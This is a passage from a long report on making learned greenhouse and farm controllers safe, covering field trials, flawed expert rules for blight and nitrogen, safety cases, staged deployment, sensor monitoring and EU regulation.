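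A higher yield also doesn't guarantee a higher profit. The HortiDaily account contains no figures for heat, electricity or CO2, and a controller can often produce more fruit by using more of all three. At AGROS, the compartment with the highest yield also had the highest costs. It still made the most profit, but that result depended on the trial's prices.

In the *IGrow* tomato pilot, as in Ohio, software did better than expert growers. Ding and Du's test in an almond orchard is more relevant to assurance because its safety check had to work outdoors, where a controller can't regulate the climate as it can in a greenhouse.

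The table compares the trials for which the design is clear enough to set side by side.

| Trial and crop | Duration | Replicates | Comparison | Result | Safety events reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGROS, cucumber | 4 months, 2023 | One compartment per method | Reference growers | Growers earned the most, the learned controller less, the twin least | None; people measured the crop by hand in case sensors failed |
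| AGROS II, cucumber | January to May 2026 | One compartment per method | Experts with a data dashboard | Twin controlled climate and water effectively; no figures | None |
| Challenge, fourth edition, dwarf tomato | 70 to 80 days, 2024 | One compartment per team | Organisers' own algorithm; no growers | All six profitable, from 4 to 34 cents per m² per day | Irrigation stopped in one compartment; two teams overruled the harvest date |
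| Ohio State, cherry tomato | End of June to mid-November | One compartment per method | Expert grower | 9.6% more yield with the software, by the vendor's account | None |

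## When does expert knowledge mislead a controller?

In the 2023 AGROS trial, the digital twin dimmed its lamps because its developers had assumed that each mole of light would produce at most 21 grams of cucumber. Most expert knowledge includes assumptions like this one. Growers can drop an assumption when they see that it doesn't hold for their crop, but a controller keeps applying it until someone changes the program. Two rules from outdoor farming show how long a correction can take.

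### A blight warning based on humid hours

Late blight, a potato disease, spreads in damp weather. British growers time their fungicide sprays against it partly by the Smith Period, a weather rule that L. P. Smith defined in 1956. The rule requires two consecutive days, each with a minimum temperature of at least 10 °C and at least 11 hours of relative humidity at or above 90%.

Dancey (2018), in *Development and Implementation of a New National Warning System for Potato Late Blight*, describes the data behind Smith's rule. An earlier British rule came from 11 years of weather and outbreak records at one agricultural college in Devon. Smith collected records of 220 outbreaks from 1950 to 1954 and concentrated on the 42 or 43 (Dancey gives both figures) that the earlier rule had missed. His new rule would have given a warning before 29 of them. This was a good reason to investigate the new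 rule further, but it didn't show how often the rule would raise a false alarm.

The Smith Period was used for about 60 years. Dancey found that nobody had reviewed it in that time, although the British weather and the strains of blight had changed. She tested the rule against outbreaks reported between 2003 and 2014, using a method that counts false alarms as well as missed outbreaks. The rule's accuracy varied considerably between regions. She then infected potato plants with current strains in controlled chambers and found substantial infection in drier conditions than the rule required.

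The best replacement she tested kept the two-day requirement and the thresholds of 10 °C and 90% humidity, but cut the humid hours required each day from 11 to six. This rule, the Hutton Criteria, became the national warning system in 2017.

In 2015 Syngenta had already tried a different correction in its own warning service, lowering the minimum temperature to 8 °C because recent research and growers' experience suggested that newer strains could infect plants in cooler weather. Agronomist & Arable Farmer's *Timely transformation for Potato Late Blight risk criteria* reports that this helped only a little in Dancey's data, while shortening the humid period helped much more.

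According to Farmers Weekly's *How spud growers will benefit from blight forecasts*, performance on historic outbreaks rose from 41% to 69% with the new rule. Part of that gain was guaranteed, because any weather that meets the Smith Period also meets the Hutton Criteria. The new rule therefore catches every outbreak the old one caught and can only add alerts, some of them false. The outbreak records probably also understate the old rule's performance slightly, because growers who sprayed after a Smith Period prevented some of the outbreaks it had correctly predicted. The chamber experiments avoid both problems, so they are important support for the change.

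A controller that could spray only after a Smith Period would leave the crop unsprayed after two nights at 12 °C with ten humid hours each, because those conditions do not qualify. In chamber experiments by Chapman (2012), summarised by Dancey, ten hours at 100% humidity led to 93% infection, eight hours to 85% and six hours to 35%. These plants had been deliberately infected, so the rates in a field would be lower.

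At 15 °C, blight symptoms took three to five days to appear. Fungicide works best before infection, so a camera that detected the first spots would be too late for the best treatment. A grower using the same alerts could have sprayed without one, and growers tend to treat such systems as a guide. One adviser quoted by the farming magazine CPM had seen blight in crops before any Smith Period occurred.

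### Nitrogen in proportion to expected yield

For almost 50 years, the usual advice to American maize growers was to apply 1.2 pounds of nitrogen for every bushel they expected to harvest, minus what the soil and the previous crop would supply. This is about 21 kg per tonne of grain. A field expected to yield 11 tonnes per hectare would need about 236 kg per hectare before the subtractions.

Rodriguez and Bullock (2015), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Stanford's “1.2 Rule” for Nitrogen Fertilizer Recommendation*, explain how George Stanford derived the number. Stanford, who introduced the rule in papers of 1966 and 1973, concluded that a maize crop at full yield contains 1.2% nitrogen by dry weight. A bushel of grain holds 49.3 pounds of dry matter, and he assumed that the rest of the plant above ground weighs the same. Each bushel therefore corresponds to 98.6 pounds of dry matter,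 of which 1.2%, or 1.18 pounds, is nitrogen.

His data came from seven field experiments in Alabama, Georgia and Mississippi in 1955 and 1957, plus some results from Nebraska that are no longer available. Rodriguez, Bullock and Boerngen (2019), in *The Origins, Implications, and Consequences of Yield-Based Nitrogen Fertilizer Management*, criticise the small amount of data, the omission of some of it and the faulty statistics. They also think a rough rule was understandable, because advisers had to tell farmers something and trials were expensive. Contrary evidence began to appear in the mid-1990s, but in 2019 yield-based methods were still part of nearly all the nitrogen software sold to farmers.

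Rodriguez and Bullock reanalysed Stanford's southern trials along with newer data from Nebraska. They estimated a nitrogen content of 0.62 to 0.86% in the four states, and their tests rejected 1.2% in all four. They assumed that yield rises in a straight line with nitrogen and then stops rising, so the exact values are uncertain.

Evidence from Illinois doesn't depend on that assumption. Science Societies, the website of the American agronomy, crop and soil science societies, describes 60 trials of maize after soybean between 1999 and 2008. Even if farmers had known their yields in advance, the rule would have recommended about 73 kg per hectare too much on prairie soils and about 22 kg per hectare too little in southern Illinois. Across large sets of such trials, the most profitable dose didn't correlate with the yield at that dose. One reason is that soil organic matter also supplies nitrogen,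 so a larger crop doesn't necessarily need more fertiliser.

In *The nitrogen fertilizer conundrum*, Thorburn, Biggs and colleagues (2024) simulated two field experiments that ran for 5 and 16 years. They concluded that even an accurate yield forecast would do little to help choose the fertilizer dose, because nitrogen losses and crop uptake vary too much.

A controller that followed the yield rule on prairie soils would therefore waste about 73 kg per hectare every year. That is about $27 an acre at the price Rodriguez and Bullock use, and some of the surplus would probably reach the groundwater. The maize would look healthy and yield well, so the controller's crop data would not reveal the mistake. Better yield forecasts wouldn't fix the error. In southern Illinois, the same controller would give the crop too little.

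The blight rule used the right variables but had one number badly wrong, so changing 11 hours to six corrected much of the error. The nitrogen rule depended on the wrong variable, so lowering the 1.2 would reduce the waste on prairie soils but increase the shortage in the south. A controller that can tune the numbers in an expert rule could correct an error like the blight rule's, but it could not correct the nitrogen rule without new variables, such as a measure of how much nitrogen the soil supplies.

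### Learned policies against simple rules

If expert rules can be this wrong, a policy that learns for itself might do better, but results from simulator comparisons have been mixed so far.

Solow and colleagues trained three standard reinforcement learning methods in WOFOSTGym to maximise yield, with no charge for fertiliser or water. On wheat, over one season, all three clearly beat a rule that alternated nitrogen and irrigation every two weeks. On jujube, a fruit tree grown for three simulated seasons, none matched a rule that applied nitrogen and water monthly. That rule requires hardly any expertise, and applying nitrogen and water regularly is hard to beat when both are free. The jujube result therefore probably shows how difficult learning becomes over several years, and is only weak evidence for the value of growers' knowledge.

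Gui and colleagues wrote more detailed rules based on published farming advice. In their crop-planning task, the policy chooses a crop, maize or soybean, and a planting week in each of 19 years. The scripted rule plants the higher-priced crop first and then alternates the two. It always plants in the middle of the planting window and ignores the soil.

The trained language model scored 1.07, with or without written reasoning, on a scale where this rule scores 1 and planting maize as early as possible every year scores 0. The standard neural network scored 0.99. The language model's gross revenue was only 4.5% higher than the rule's.

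Learning had a larger advantage in the crop-variety test. These are the results for policies trained on four crops, in tonnes per hectare after subtracting the cost of inputs:

| Policy | Crops seen in training | New crops |
|---|---|---|
| No fertiliser or irrigation | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| Scripted rules | 1.15 | 0.57 |
| Neural network, one pass over each batch | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Neural network, eight passes | 2.20 | 1.77 |
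| Language model with reasoning | 2.03 | 1.63 |

The neural network that did worse than doing nothing had trained on each batch of simulated seasons only once. When it trained on each batch eight times, it beat the rules easily, and with four or eight training crops it also beat the language model. The poor result therefore came largely from the training schedule and is weak evidence on whether a network needs built-in knowledge. Despite its high average, the language model did worse than doing nothing in 17% of test seasons on familiar crops and 33% on new ones.

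The scripted rules may not represent expert knowledge well, because Gui and colleagues didn't calibrate them against experts. In the weather test, the rules scored lower than applying no inputs in eight of ten combinations of crop and weather. For potatoes in normal weather, they scored 0.03 tonnes per hectare, compared with 0.10 for no inputs and 8.55 for the language model. Farmers who follow published potato advice usually harvest far more than 0.03 tonnes per hectare, so the rules probably don't suit the simulator's soils.

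A simple schedule did well on simulated maize in DSSAT, scoring 7.36 with three nitrogen doses and 16 irrigations on fixed days. The language model trained on the same task scored 6.97 with reasoning and 7.78 without it. These comparisons partly measure how well each set of rules matches a simulator, so they can't show whether expert knowledge helps on a farm.

### Can more computing replace the experts?

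Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued against building human knowledge into AI systems in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision repeatedly built in what people knew, which helped at first, but that general methods of search and learning overtook those systems as computing became cheaper. If farming follows the same pattern, the work of writing down growers' rules will look wasted in a decade or two.

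A chess or Go program that plays against itself follows the same rules as in a real match, so more computing gives it more real experience. In farming, more computing adds only simulated experience. WOFOSTGym can simulate a season of maize in 0.34 seconds, or about 250,000 a day on one computer, but a real field still produces one maize crop a year. Solow and colleagues therefore consider training in real fields infeasible.

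More computing produces more simulated seasons, but they all rest on equations that people wrote. If a disease simulator assumes that infection needs 11 humid hours, a policy could train in it for a billion seasons and still leave potatoes unsprayed after ten humid hours. A grower would also find this assumption harder to notice in the simulator's code than in a written spraying rule. Solow and colleagues advise caution in moving policies from their simulator to the field.

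Sutton's argument is stronger inside a simulator. The neural network improved from 0.46 to 2.20 through more computation on the same number of simulated seasons, with no added agronomy. His argument may also hold for tasks with plentiful data, such as recognising pests in photographs. His warning that built-in knowledge can hold back later progress fits the nitrogen rule, which stayed in commercial software long after trials had contradicted it.

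For seasonal decisions on a real crop, the number of harvests limits the data, and faster processors can't change that. Records pooled from thousands of farms could eventually make up much of the shortfall. Until then, a developer who leaves out expert knowledge has to replace it, usually with a simulator built by other experts.

### New places, new strains and conflicting experts

Smith knew that his blight rule would work better in some places than others. He added a "near miss" category that accepted eight humid hours in areas sheltered by hills, where the air is drier. In Norway, where potatoes grow further north, forecasters lowered the minimum temperature in their rule from 10 to 8 °C. A controller sold in several countries would need such adjustments for each country, and someone would have to check each one against local outbreaks.

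The disease also changes. Dancey reports that one strain common in Britain resists the fungicide metalaxyl and that a newer one is less sensitive to fluazinam. A controller with a fixed list of products could spray on the right day with a chemical that no longer works well.

Better sensors can also make an old rule unreliable. National blight warnings use weather stations, which may be on an airfield some distance from the crop. A full potato canopy holds moisture for longer than the open air, and irrigation adds more. If a developer replaced the station's humidity readings with those from a sensor among the leaves, the rule would probably count more humid hours and trigger more sprays. The developer would need to recalibrate the rule, even though the new readings better reflect conditions in the crop.

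Experts have also reached different rules for the same disease. Dancey compares several national systems, some of which appear here in simplified form:

| Rule | Minimum temperature | Humidity | Rain or wet leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1953 | 10 °C | At least 90% for 12 hours, or 16 if the leaves are not wet | Wet leaves shorten the period |
| Smith Period, Britain, 1956 | 10 °C | At least 90% for 11 hours, two days running | Not used |
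| Switzerland, 1990 | 10 °C | At least 90% for 6 hours | 6 hours of rain |
| Norway, 1995 | 8 °C | At least 75% at midnight | At least 0.1 mm of rain |
| Hutton Criteria, Britain, 2017 | 10 °C | At least 90% for 6 hours, two days running | Not used |

After two dry nights at 11 °C with eight humid hours each, only the Hutton Criteria would give a warning. Some of the differences between the rules reflect local climates, and the Swiss rule has a slightly different purpose, since it concerns the production of new spores rather than infection. But a developer still has to choose which rule a controller should follow, and that choice would hide the disagreement from the grower.

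A controller could instead run several rules and weigh the cost of each possible mistake. If a spray costs €40 per hectare and an uncontrolled outbreak costs €1,500, spraying pays when it has more than about a 3% chance of preventing an outbreak, so a credible warning from one rule out of five might be enough. But the controller can't spray after every weak warning, because some products allow only three or four uses a season and frequent use encourages resistance. When the rules conflict and few sprays remain, the controller could show the grower the conflict and let them decide.

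### Limits that hide their own errors

Growers eventually see outbreaks if a blight rule gives too few warnings. But a rule that prescribes too much fertiliser or too many sprays usually leaves a healthy crop, so nobody has an obvious reason to question it. This may be part of why the nitrogen rule lasted so long.

Turning such a rule into a hard limit makes the error even harder to find. If a controller were never allowed to apply less nitrogen than the yield rule recommends, its records would contain no crops grown with less, even after ten years, so neither off-policy evaluation nor a learning algorithm could use them to find the error.

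The corrections to both rules relied on evidence that a farm strictly following the rule would not have produced. Rodriguez and Bullock analysed experimental plots in Illinois that received between zero and about 360 kg of nitrogen per hectare, and Dancey deliberately infected plants under conditions that the Smith Period treated as low risk.

A controller shouldn't experiment with every limit. A limit on toxic gas in a barn protects people and animals, and researchers can study it safely in a test facility. A minimum nitrogen dose is mostly based on what somebody once believed was profitable, so a developer could let the controller try lower doses on a few randomly chosen strips. If the strips cover 5% of the field and lose a fifth of their profit, the whole field's profit falls by 1%.

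### Revising a rule with cautious trials

A rule is easier to correct if it comes with a statement of how uncertain it is. Suppose agronomists expect the best nitrogen dose on a field to be 150 kg per hectare, with a standard deviation of 30 kg, and a strip trial then estimates 110 kg with a standard deviation of 20 kg. Bayesian updating weights each figure by one over its variance:

(150/30² + 110/20²) ÷ (1/30² + 1/20²) ≈ 122 kg

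The new standard deviation is about 17 kg. If the agronomists had claimed a standard deviation of only 5 kg, the same trial would have moved the estimate only to 148 kg. An overconfident expert can therefore do nearly as much harm as a fixed rule, so developers should compare experts' stated uncertainties with the errors in their past advice.

A newer American method for choosing nitrogen rates comes closer to this. It averages the results of many trials to find the rate with the highest expected return. According to Science Societies' *The MRTN approach to making nitrogen rate recommendations*, the method's calculator also gives the range of rates whose expected return is within $1 per acre of the best. A grower or controller can use less nitrogen by choosing the lower end of that range, and give up no more than $1 per acre in expected return.

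An August 2026 article on Science Societies criticizes this replacement too, arguing that any fixed rate, whether it comes from a yield goal or from trials, will be too high in dry years and too low in wet ones. The range describes uncertainty about the average return, so it doesn't show how far next season's best dose might be from the average.

Each season, a bandit method picks one option, such as a nitrogen dose or a planting date, and observes only that option's result. It mostly picks options that have done well but sometimes tries one with too few results to judge. A standard bandit method looks for the highest average result, which may not suit a farmer who could be ruined by one bad year.

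A risk-averse bandit ranks options by their results in bad seasons, often using conditional value at risk, which is the average of the worst results, such as the worst 20%. Suppose one dose earns €700 per hectare in nine seasons out of ten and loses €200 in the other, while a second earns €580 in nine seasons and €500 in the tenth. The first has the higher average, €610 compared with €572. But its worst two seasons in ten average €250, compared with €540 for the second, so a risk-averse bandit would choose the second.

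The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking of learned policies. In the crop-variety test by Gui and colleagues, the language model had a much higher average than doing nothing. But in its worst tenth of seasons, it lost an average of between 0.37 and 0.56 tonnes per hectare, while doing nothing averaged about zero. A farmer who cared mainly about bad years would have reason to reject it.

Risk-averse bandits still have to try an option to learn about it, so they need small trial areas and a list of options that excludes obviously dangerous ones. They suit decisions that a farm makes once or a few times a season, and would be impractical for a thousand hourly heating settings. They also learn slowly about the bad seasons that most affect their choices. With one result a year, the worst tenth of ten years' results is a single season, and extra trial strips don't add seasons. For the first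 several years, the program's estimate of a bad season would come mostly from a crop model or an agronomist.

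## What would a convincing safety case contain, and what does the law require?

A farm may need many years to gather good evidence of how the software performs in bad seasons, but the grower has to decide before then whether to let it run. A safety case sets out the grounds for that decision in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use and place.

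### A safety case for one lettuce greenhouse

Suppose a learned policy chooses setpoints for heating, vents, CO2 and irrigation every half hour in a winter lettuce greenhouse. A separate program blocks any setpoint outside the grower's limits, and a fallback controller with hand-written rules can take over. The safety case's top claim might be that, for this greenhouse, lettuce variety and software version, the controller will not injure anyone or destroy the crop from October to March. Without those conditions, the claim would cover every greenhouse in every season, and nobody could collect enough evidence for it.

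The argument breaks the top claim into smaller claims that people can check. The last two go beyond safety in the narrow sense, but a grower would want them in the same document.

| Claim | Why it should hold | Evidence | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No setpoint outside the limits reaches the equipment | Ordinary code checks each one after the policy | Review of the code and a million extreme proposals | Hours |
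| The fallback takes over within ten minutes | It has its own thermometer and power supply | Testers disconnect, freeze and mislead the main controller | Days |
| The software notices a failed sensor | It compares three thermometers | Testers unplug, freeze and warm them | Days |
| CO2 can't reach a level that harms staff | A separate alarm closes the valve | Test gas released at the alarm | One day |
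| The air stays above 5 °C on cold nights | Protective software turns the heating on early | Measurements on cold, windy nights | One or two winters |
| The crop earns as much as under the grower | The policy did well in simulation | Crops in paired compartments | Years |
| Soil and drainage water don't get worse | The software caps water and fertiliser | Repeated samples | Years |

### Where York's method runs short of data

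The best-known method for building such a case around machine learning comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), divides the work into six stages. Developers define what the learned component must do for the whole system to be safe, turn that into measurable requirements, gather data, train the model, have an independent team verify it, and test it inside the working system. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an emergency braking system in cars, the process produces 34 pieces of evidence.

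The first two stages depend mainly on expertise, so they suit farming fairly well, but they still require someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues suggest comparing the new system with an existing one, which here would be the grower. But if a grower has lost one crop in 60, the true loss rate could be between 0.04% and 9%, so "no worse than the grower" is a vague target.

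The data stage is harder because AMLAS requires the data to cover the conditions in which the system will work, and these multiply quickly. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction give 16,856 combinations.

A greenhouse can collect data across its range of climate conditions fairly quickly. Five bands of outdoor temperature, four of sunlight, three of wind and four crop ages make 240 combinations, and the sensors produce 17,520 half-hourly records a year. Collecting data on whole crops takes much longer. If planting season, type of weather, variety and disease pressure give 108 kinds of crop, a greenhouse that grows nine crops a year needs at least 12 years to grow each kind once.

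Verification has a similar problem, because the independent team must test the model on data that the developers have never seen. A farm with three winters of records might keep one back for this test. If the model fails and the developers use the result to improve it, that winter no longer counts as unseen data, and the team must wait a year for another.

Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to policies learned by trial and error, replacing the fixed datasets with plans for training, testing and verification.

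Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach its goal in at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle in at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. The developers test it 1,000 times. The verification team then runs 500 trials from random positions, 250 that begin close to the obstacle, and 5,000 more to build a simplified mathematical model of its behaviour. At one trial per crop, a single greenhouse growing nine lettuce crops a year would need 750 years to run 6,750 trials.

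Even 1,000 trials leave some doubt about whether the vehicle meets its requirements. It reached its goal in 60.2% of the developers' tests, but the margin of error is about three percentage points, so the true rate could be below 60%. The limit on steps in unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the published figure of about 16 is an average, so many missions could have exceeded 20.

The trials that started near the obstacle are the most useful for farming. The vehicle met its targets from random starting positions, but when it started near the obstacle, its success rate fell to 57.6% and its average time in unsafe zones rose to 23.5 steps. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise going back to the planning stage. In a greenhouse, testers could start the controller with the air just above its minimum temperature and the heating pipes cold. This test would take one night instead of a season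 and would cover conditions that a mild winter might never produce.

Imrie and colleagues could also assume that their simulator captured the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly, because the vehicle existed only in that simulator. No crop model can capture a real field perfectly, so anyone who uses the method on a farm has to argue separately, with field data, that the simulated crop responds like the real one.

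The University of York has not yet filled this gap with its own farming guidance. In August 2026 its *Agriculture* page stated that the university's Body of Knowledge, an online collection of safety guidance, contained nothing based on agricultural research. The page directs farm developers to general entries on hazards, security and training data.

### Tests that take days and tests that take years

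The earlier rule for rare failures, that n trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n, is much more practical when each trial is short. If testers can force the fallback controller to take over every 20 minutes, 300 takeovers take 100 hours, or a little over four days. If all 300 succeed, they rule out a failure rate above about 1%, whereas ruling out the same rate for ruined crops took 300 seasons.

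The takeovers must differ from one another for this to work, because three hundred repetitions on one mild night would test only one situation. Testers would need to vary the fault, the time of day and the weather, and include awkward cases such as a main controller that keeps running but sends the same setpoint for hours.

Partial assurance is possible because fast tests can show that the protection is reliable even if nobody knows how reliable the policy is. Hawkins and colleagues note that a fallback without machine learning can lower the burden of proof on the learned part. Suppose the policy would let the greenhouse get dangerously cold in one season out of five, and the fallback fails to take over one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the crop is in danger in one season out of 500.

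This argument weakens quickly if the policy and the fallback share faults. If a tenth of the policy's dangerous decisions come from a faulty thermometer that also makes the fallback fail, the risk rises to about one season in 46. The fallback in the table therefore has its own thermometer, and testers should check that the two are separate.

Some faults that look like bad luck are quick to test for. In the dwarf tomato trial, one team's irrigation stopped because the pots on a scale gave misleading weights. Putting an extra pot on the scale beforehand might have revealed the problem in an afternoon, if somebody had thought of it. The fault belongs at the level of the whole system, since the software, the scale and the staff could each have done what they were supposed to do. York's separate SACE guidance covers the whole system and the people who interact with it. Lloyd's Register Foundation's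 *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems* describes SACE's eight stages.

None of this shows that the controller grows lettuce well. A policy could stay within every limit, never trigger the fallback and still earn 8% less than the grower each year. It could keep the humidity just below the limit for weeks while mould spreads, or let salt build up in the soil. The safety case should list profit, mould and salt as open questions, with the date by which the farm expects to have evidence. Otherwise a reader could mistake a thorough test of the limits for a test of the whole system.

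### From silent running to acting alone

A farm can collect the slower evidence while it gradually gives the controller more to do. The criteria below are examples, and a higher-stakes crop would need stricter ones.

| Step | What the controller does | Criterion for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Proposes setpoints that nobody uses | Six weeks including ten frosty nights; it notices every sensor fault that testers create |
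| Advice | Sends the grower a plan each day | One full crop; the grower catches at least 18 of 20 deliberate errors |
| Narrow bounds | Acts within 2 °C of the grower's plan | Six crops beside a compartment run by the grower, with no clear loss |
| Acting alone | Acts within the full limits | None; it goes back a step after a major update or an unexplained fault |

Hawkins and colleagues call the first step a shadow deployment, because the new system runs in the real environment while a proven one stays in control. This tests sensors, data connections and limits well, but it can't show how the crop would have responded to the new system's settings, because the plants only receive the grower's. The new system also never has to deal with the results of its own mistakes.

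In the second step, the share of plans the grower accepts is a poor criterion, because a grower who trusts the software too much would accept nearly everything and the controller would appear to pass. Putting deliberate errors in the plans tests the grower and the software together. But 20 errors give only a rough estimate, since catching 18 is compatible with a true detection rate from 68% to 99%.

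The third step produces the first real evidence about yield. Suppose yields from identically managed compartments differ by about 5%, and the controllers swap compartments between crops. Six pairs of crops then give roughly an 80% chance of detecting an 8% loss. Growing six pairs takes about eight months with lettuce and six years with wheat. A 3% loss would probably go unnoticed, so the comparison should continue after the controller starts to act alone.

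A retrained policy can behave quite differently from the old one, which is a reason to go back a step after every major update. Hawkins and colleagues apply their deployment process to updates as well as to the first release. Vendors may object that this slows improvement, but a farm can at least reuse the evidence for parts that haven't changed, such as the fallback and the CO2 alarm.

### Faulty sensors and unfamiliar weather

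The simplest checks flag readings that are impossible, change too fast or never change. A greenhouse thermometer that shows exactly 20.0 °C for three hours is probably stuck. Comparing two thermometers shows when they disagree but not which one is wrong, so the greenhouse in the safety case has three.

Slow drift is harder to catch. A humidity sensor that drifts by half a percentage point a week is only about three points out at the end of a 40-day crop, so a check that allows a five-point difference between sensors won't detect it. Tests that last a few days will also miss it. Regular calibration against a reference instrument is a better defence.

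The controller should also recognise conditions that its training didn't cover. Hawkins and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the inputs stay close to the training data. Checking each input separately isn't enough, because two ordinary values can form a strange combination. Suppose windy nights in the training records were usually mild, with a correlation ρ of 0.6 between wind speed and temperature. Let z₁ and z₂ be tonight's temperature and wind speed, measured in standard deviations from their averages. A common measure of how unusual the pair is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

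d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

For a mild, windy night with temperature and wind both two standard deviations above average, d² is 5. For a cold, windy night with temperature two standard deviations below average and wind two above, it is 20. If both variables follow a bell curve, about 8% of training records would have a d² above 5, but fewer than one in 20,000 would have a d² above 20. The controller should hand over to the fallback on the second night, even though its training records include nights that cold and nights that windy.

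The alarm threshold also matters. If one ordinary reading in 100 triggers an alarm, a controller that checks every half hour will raise a false alarm about every two days, and the grower will soon ignore them. If only one in 10,000 does, false alarms will come about seven months apart, but the monitor will miss more of the moderately unusual nights.

This method can only use what the sensors measure, so a new strain of mould in ordinary weather would look familiar. For a policy trained in a simulator, "close to the training data" means close to simulated conditions, where the simulated crop may have responded differently from a real one.

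The farm also needs a log that somebody can use months later. AMLAS includes a record of erroneous behaviour, and Imrie and colleagues add that for reinforcement learning this record must cover sequences of events, since a single action may look harmless on its own. Every half hour, the greenhouse could store the sensor readings, the setpoint the policy proposed, the setpoint the equipment received, the reason for any difference, and the software version. A 40-day crop produces only 1,920 such records, so there is little reason to delete them before the harvest results are in.

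### Will the grower notice?

Every greenhouse with a learned controller should have a switch that transfers control to the fallback without going through the learned software. The switch is useful only if someone notices the problem in time. If the air in the greenhouse is at 10 °C and cools by 4 °C an hour, it reaches freezing in two and a half hours. A grower who lives half an hour away can probably save the crop if an alarm wakes them, but not if they rely on checking a screen in the morning.

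People tend to notice less when an automated system is also monitoring. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. Students with the aid did worse than those without it. They missed events that the aid failed to report, and they followed its wrong advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

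Students in a simulator are not experienced growers, and direct evidence from farms is scarce. *Artificial intelligence in farming* (Gardezi, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) reports a growing concern that farmers give AI recommendations too much scientific weight, but offers no measurement of this. It also points out that a farmer can question a crop consultant but has little or no chance to question advice on a phone. The officers in Ghana corrected some of the pest-control advice they reviewed, but nobody counted the faults they overlooked.

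Until someone measures this on working farms, a safety case shouldn't treat the grower's attention as a reliable backup. Hawkins and colleagues likewise want developers to consider automation bias when they decide how much responsibility for safety a person can take on. Nobody will carefully check four new setpoints every half hour, but a developer can make the task easier. A grower might well read one daily plan that highlights the three settings furthest from normal.

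### An older model in livestock barns

European law has long required independent protection in animal houses. Under Council Directive 98/58/EC, if animals depend on artificial ventilation, the farm must have a backup system that can supply enough fresh air if the main one fails. It must also have an alarm that warns of a breakdown, and must test the alarm regularly. At least once a day, someone must inspect the automatic equipment that the animals depend on. *Council Directive 1999/74/EC* (1999) adds requirements for laying hens.

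The rule works well for software because it doesn't depend on how the main controller makes decisions. An inspector can check the backup fan and the alarm without understanding a neural network. England, now outside the EU, has kept the requirement in its own regulations, which also require the alarm to work when the mains power fails.

The rule covers failure of the ventilation system, but a learned controller could run a working fan at the wrong speed, which isn't obviously a failure. An alarm based on the air temperature would catch this, but only if its threshold is right. In the Leicestershire chicken shed, someone had set the alarm 10 °C too high. A test should therefore check both whether the alarm sounds and at what temperature.

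Greenhouse crops have no equivalent rule, since the directive exists to protect animals. A greenhouse has the same protection only if the grower chooses it or an insurer asks for it.

### How the EU AI Act treats farm software

Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) changed several of the relevant rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

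A system can be high-risk because of its use, and the Act's Annex III lists the uses that count, such as biometric identification, recruitment, and safety in the supply of water or electricity. Choosing a crop's temperature or fertiliser dose is not on the list, and the 2026 amendments do not change it.

A system can also be high-risk if it is a product covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. The amended Act excludes software used only for the non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation and automation, which describes most greenhouse controllers. But the exclusion doesn't apply if a failure would endanger health and safety.

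The lettuce controller could therefore be a safety component or not, depending on what it controls. If it only balances heating costs against growth, it is an optimiser. If it also controls the CO2 valve and nothing else would stop a dangerous build-up, its failure could harm a worker, so it could be a safety component even if the vendor calls it an optimiser. A separate CO2 alarm makes the greenhouse safer and probably strengthens the argument that the controller is not a safety component.

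The wording is less clear about crops. The new definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers property, such as a lettuce crop. But the paragraph that limits the exclusion for optimisers mentions only health and safety, so a vendor could reasonably argue that a risk to the crop alone doesn't count. Courts or official guidance may have to settle this. It will seldom matter in practice, because few climate controllers are part of a product that needs outside assessment.

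Even when a system is low-risk, businesses that supply or use AI must take measures to help their staff understand it, though they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. A greenhouse company could meet this duty partly by training staff to recognise the controller's known faults and to use the override.

### Moving machines and wrong doses

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers hazards such as a driverless tractor hitting someone or a motorised vent crushing a hand. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act's Annex I, so most of the Act's high-risk requirements no longer apply to it directly. Instead, the European Commission must write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that, in principle, a manufacturer should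 then not need a separate AI Act assessment.

The Machinery Regulation also requires pesticide sprayers to let the operator adjust the application rate accurately. This helps if the machine delivers a different dose from the one selected, but not if the software selects the wrong dose.

The main farm machinery standards have the same gap. ISO 18497 covers the safety of partly automated and autonomous agricultural machines, and ISO 25119 covers the safety-related parts of control systems on tractors and other mobile machines. According to BSI's *Supporting the adoption of autonomous farming machinery*, Britain's code of practice for autonomous mobile machines, BS 8646:2023, covers greenhouses and polytunnels as well as fields, but only for machines that move around in them. The code consists of recommendations and is not itself law.

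| Rule or standard | Moving machinery | Wrong dose or setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 98/58/EC | No | Partly: backup and alarm for animal ventilation |
| AI Act, as amended | Mostly through the Machinery Regulation | Only in the rare cases that count as high-risk |
| Machinery Regulation | Yes | Only if it makes the machine dangerous |
| ISO 18497 and ISO 25119 | Yes | No |
| BS 8646:2023, Britain | Yes | No |

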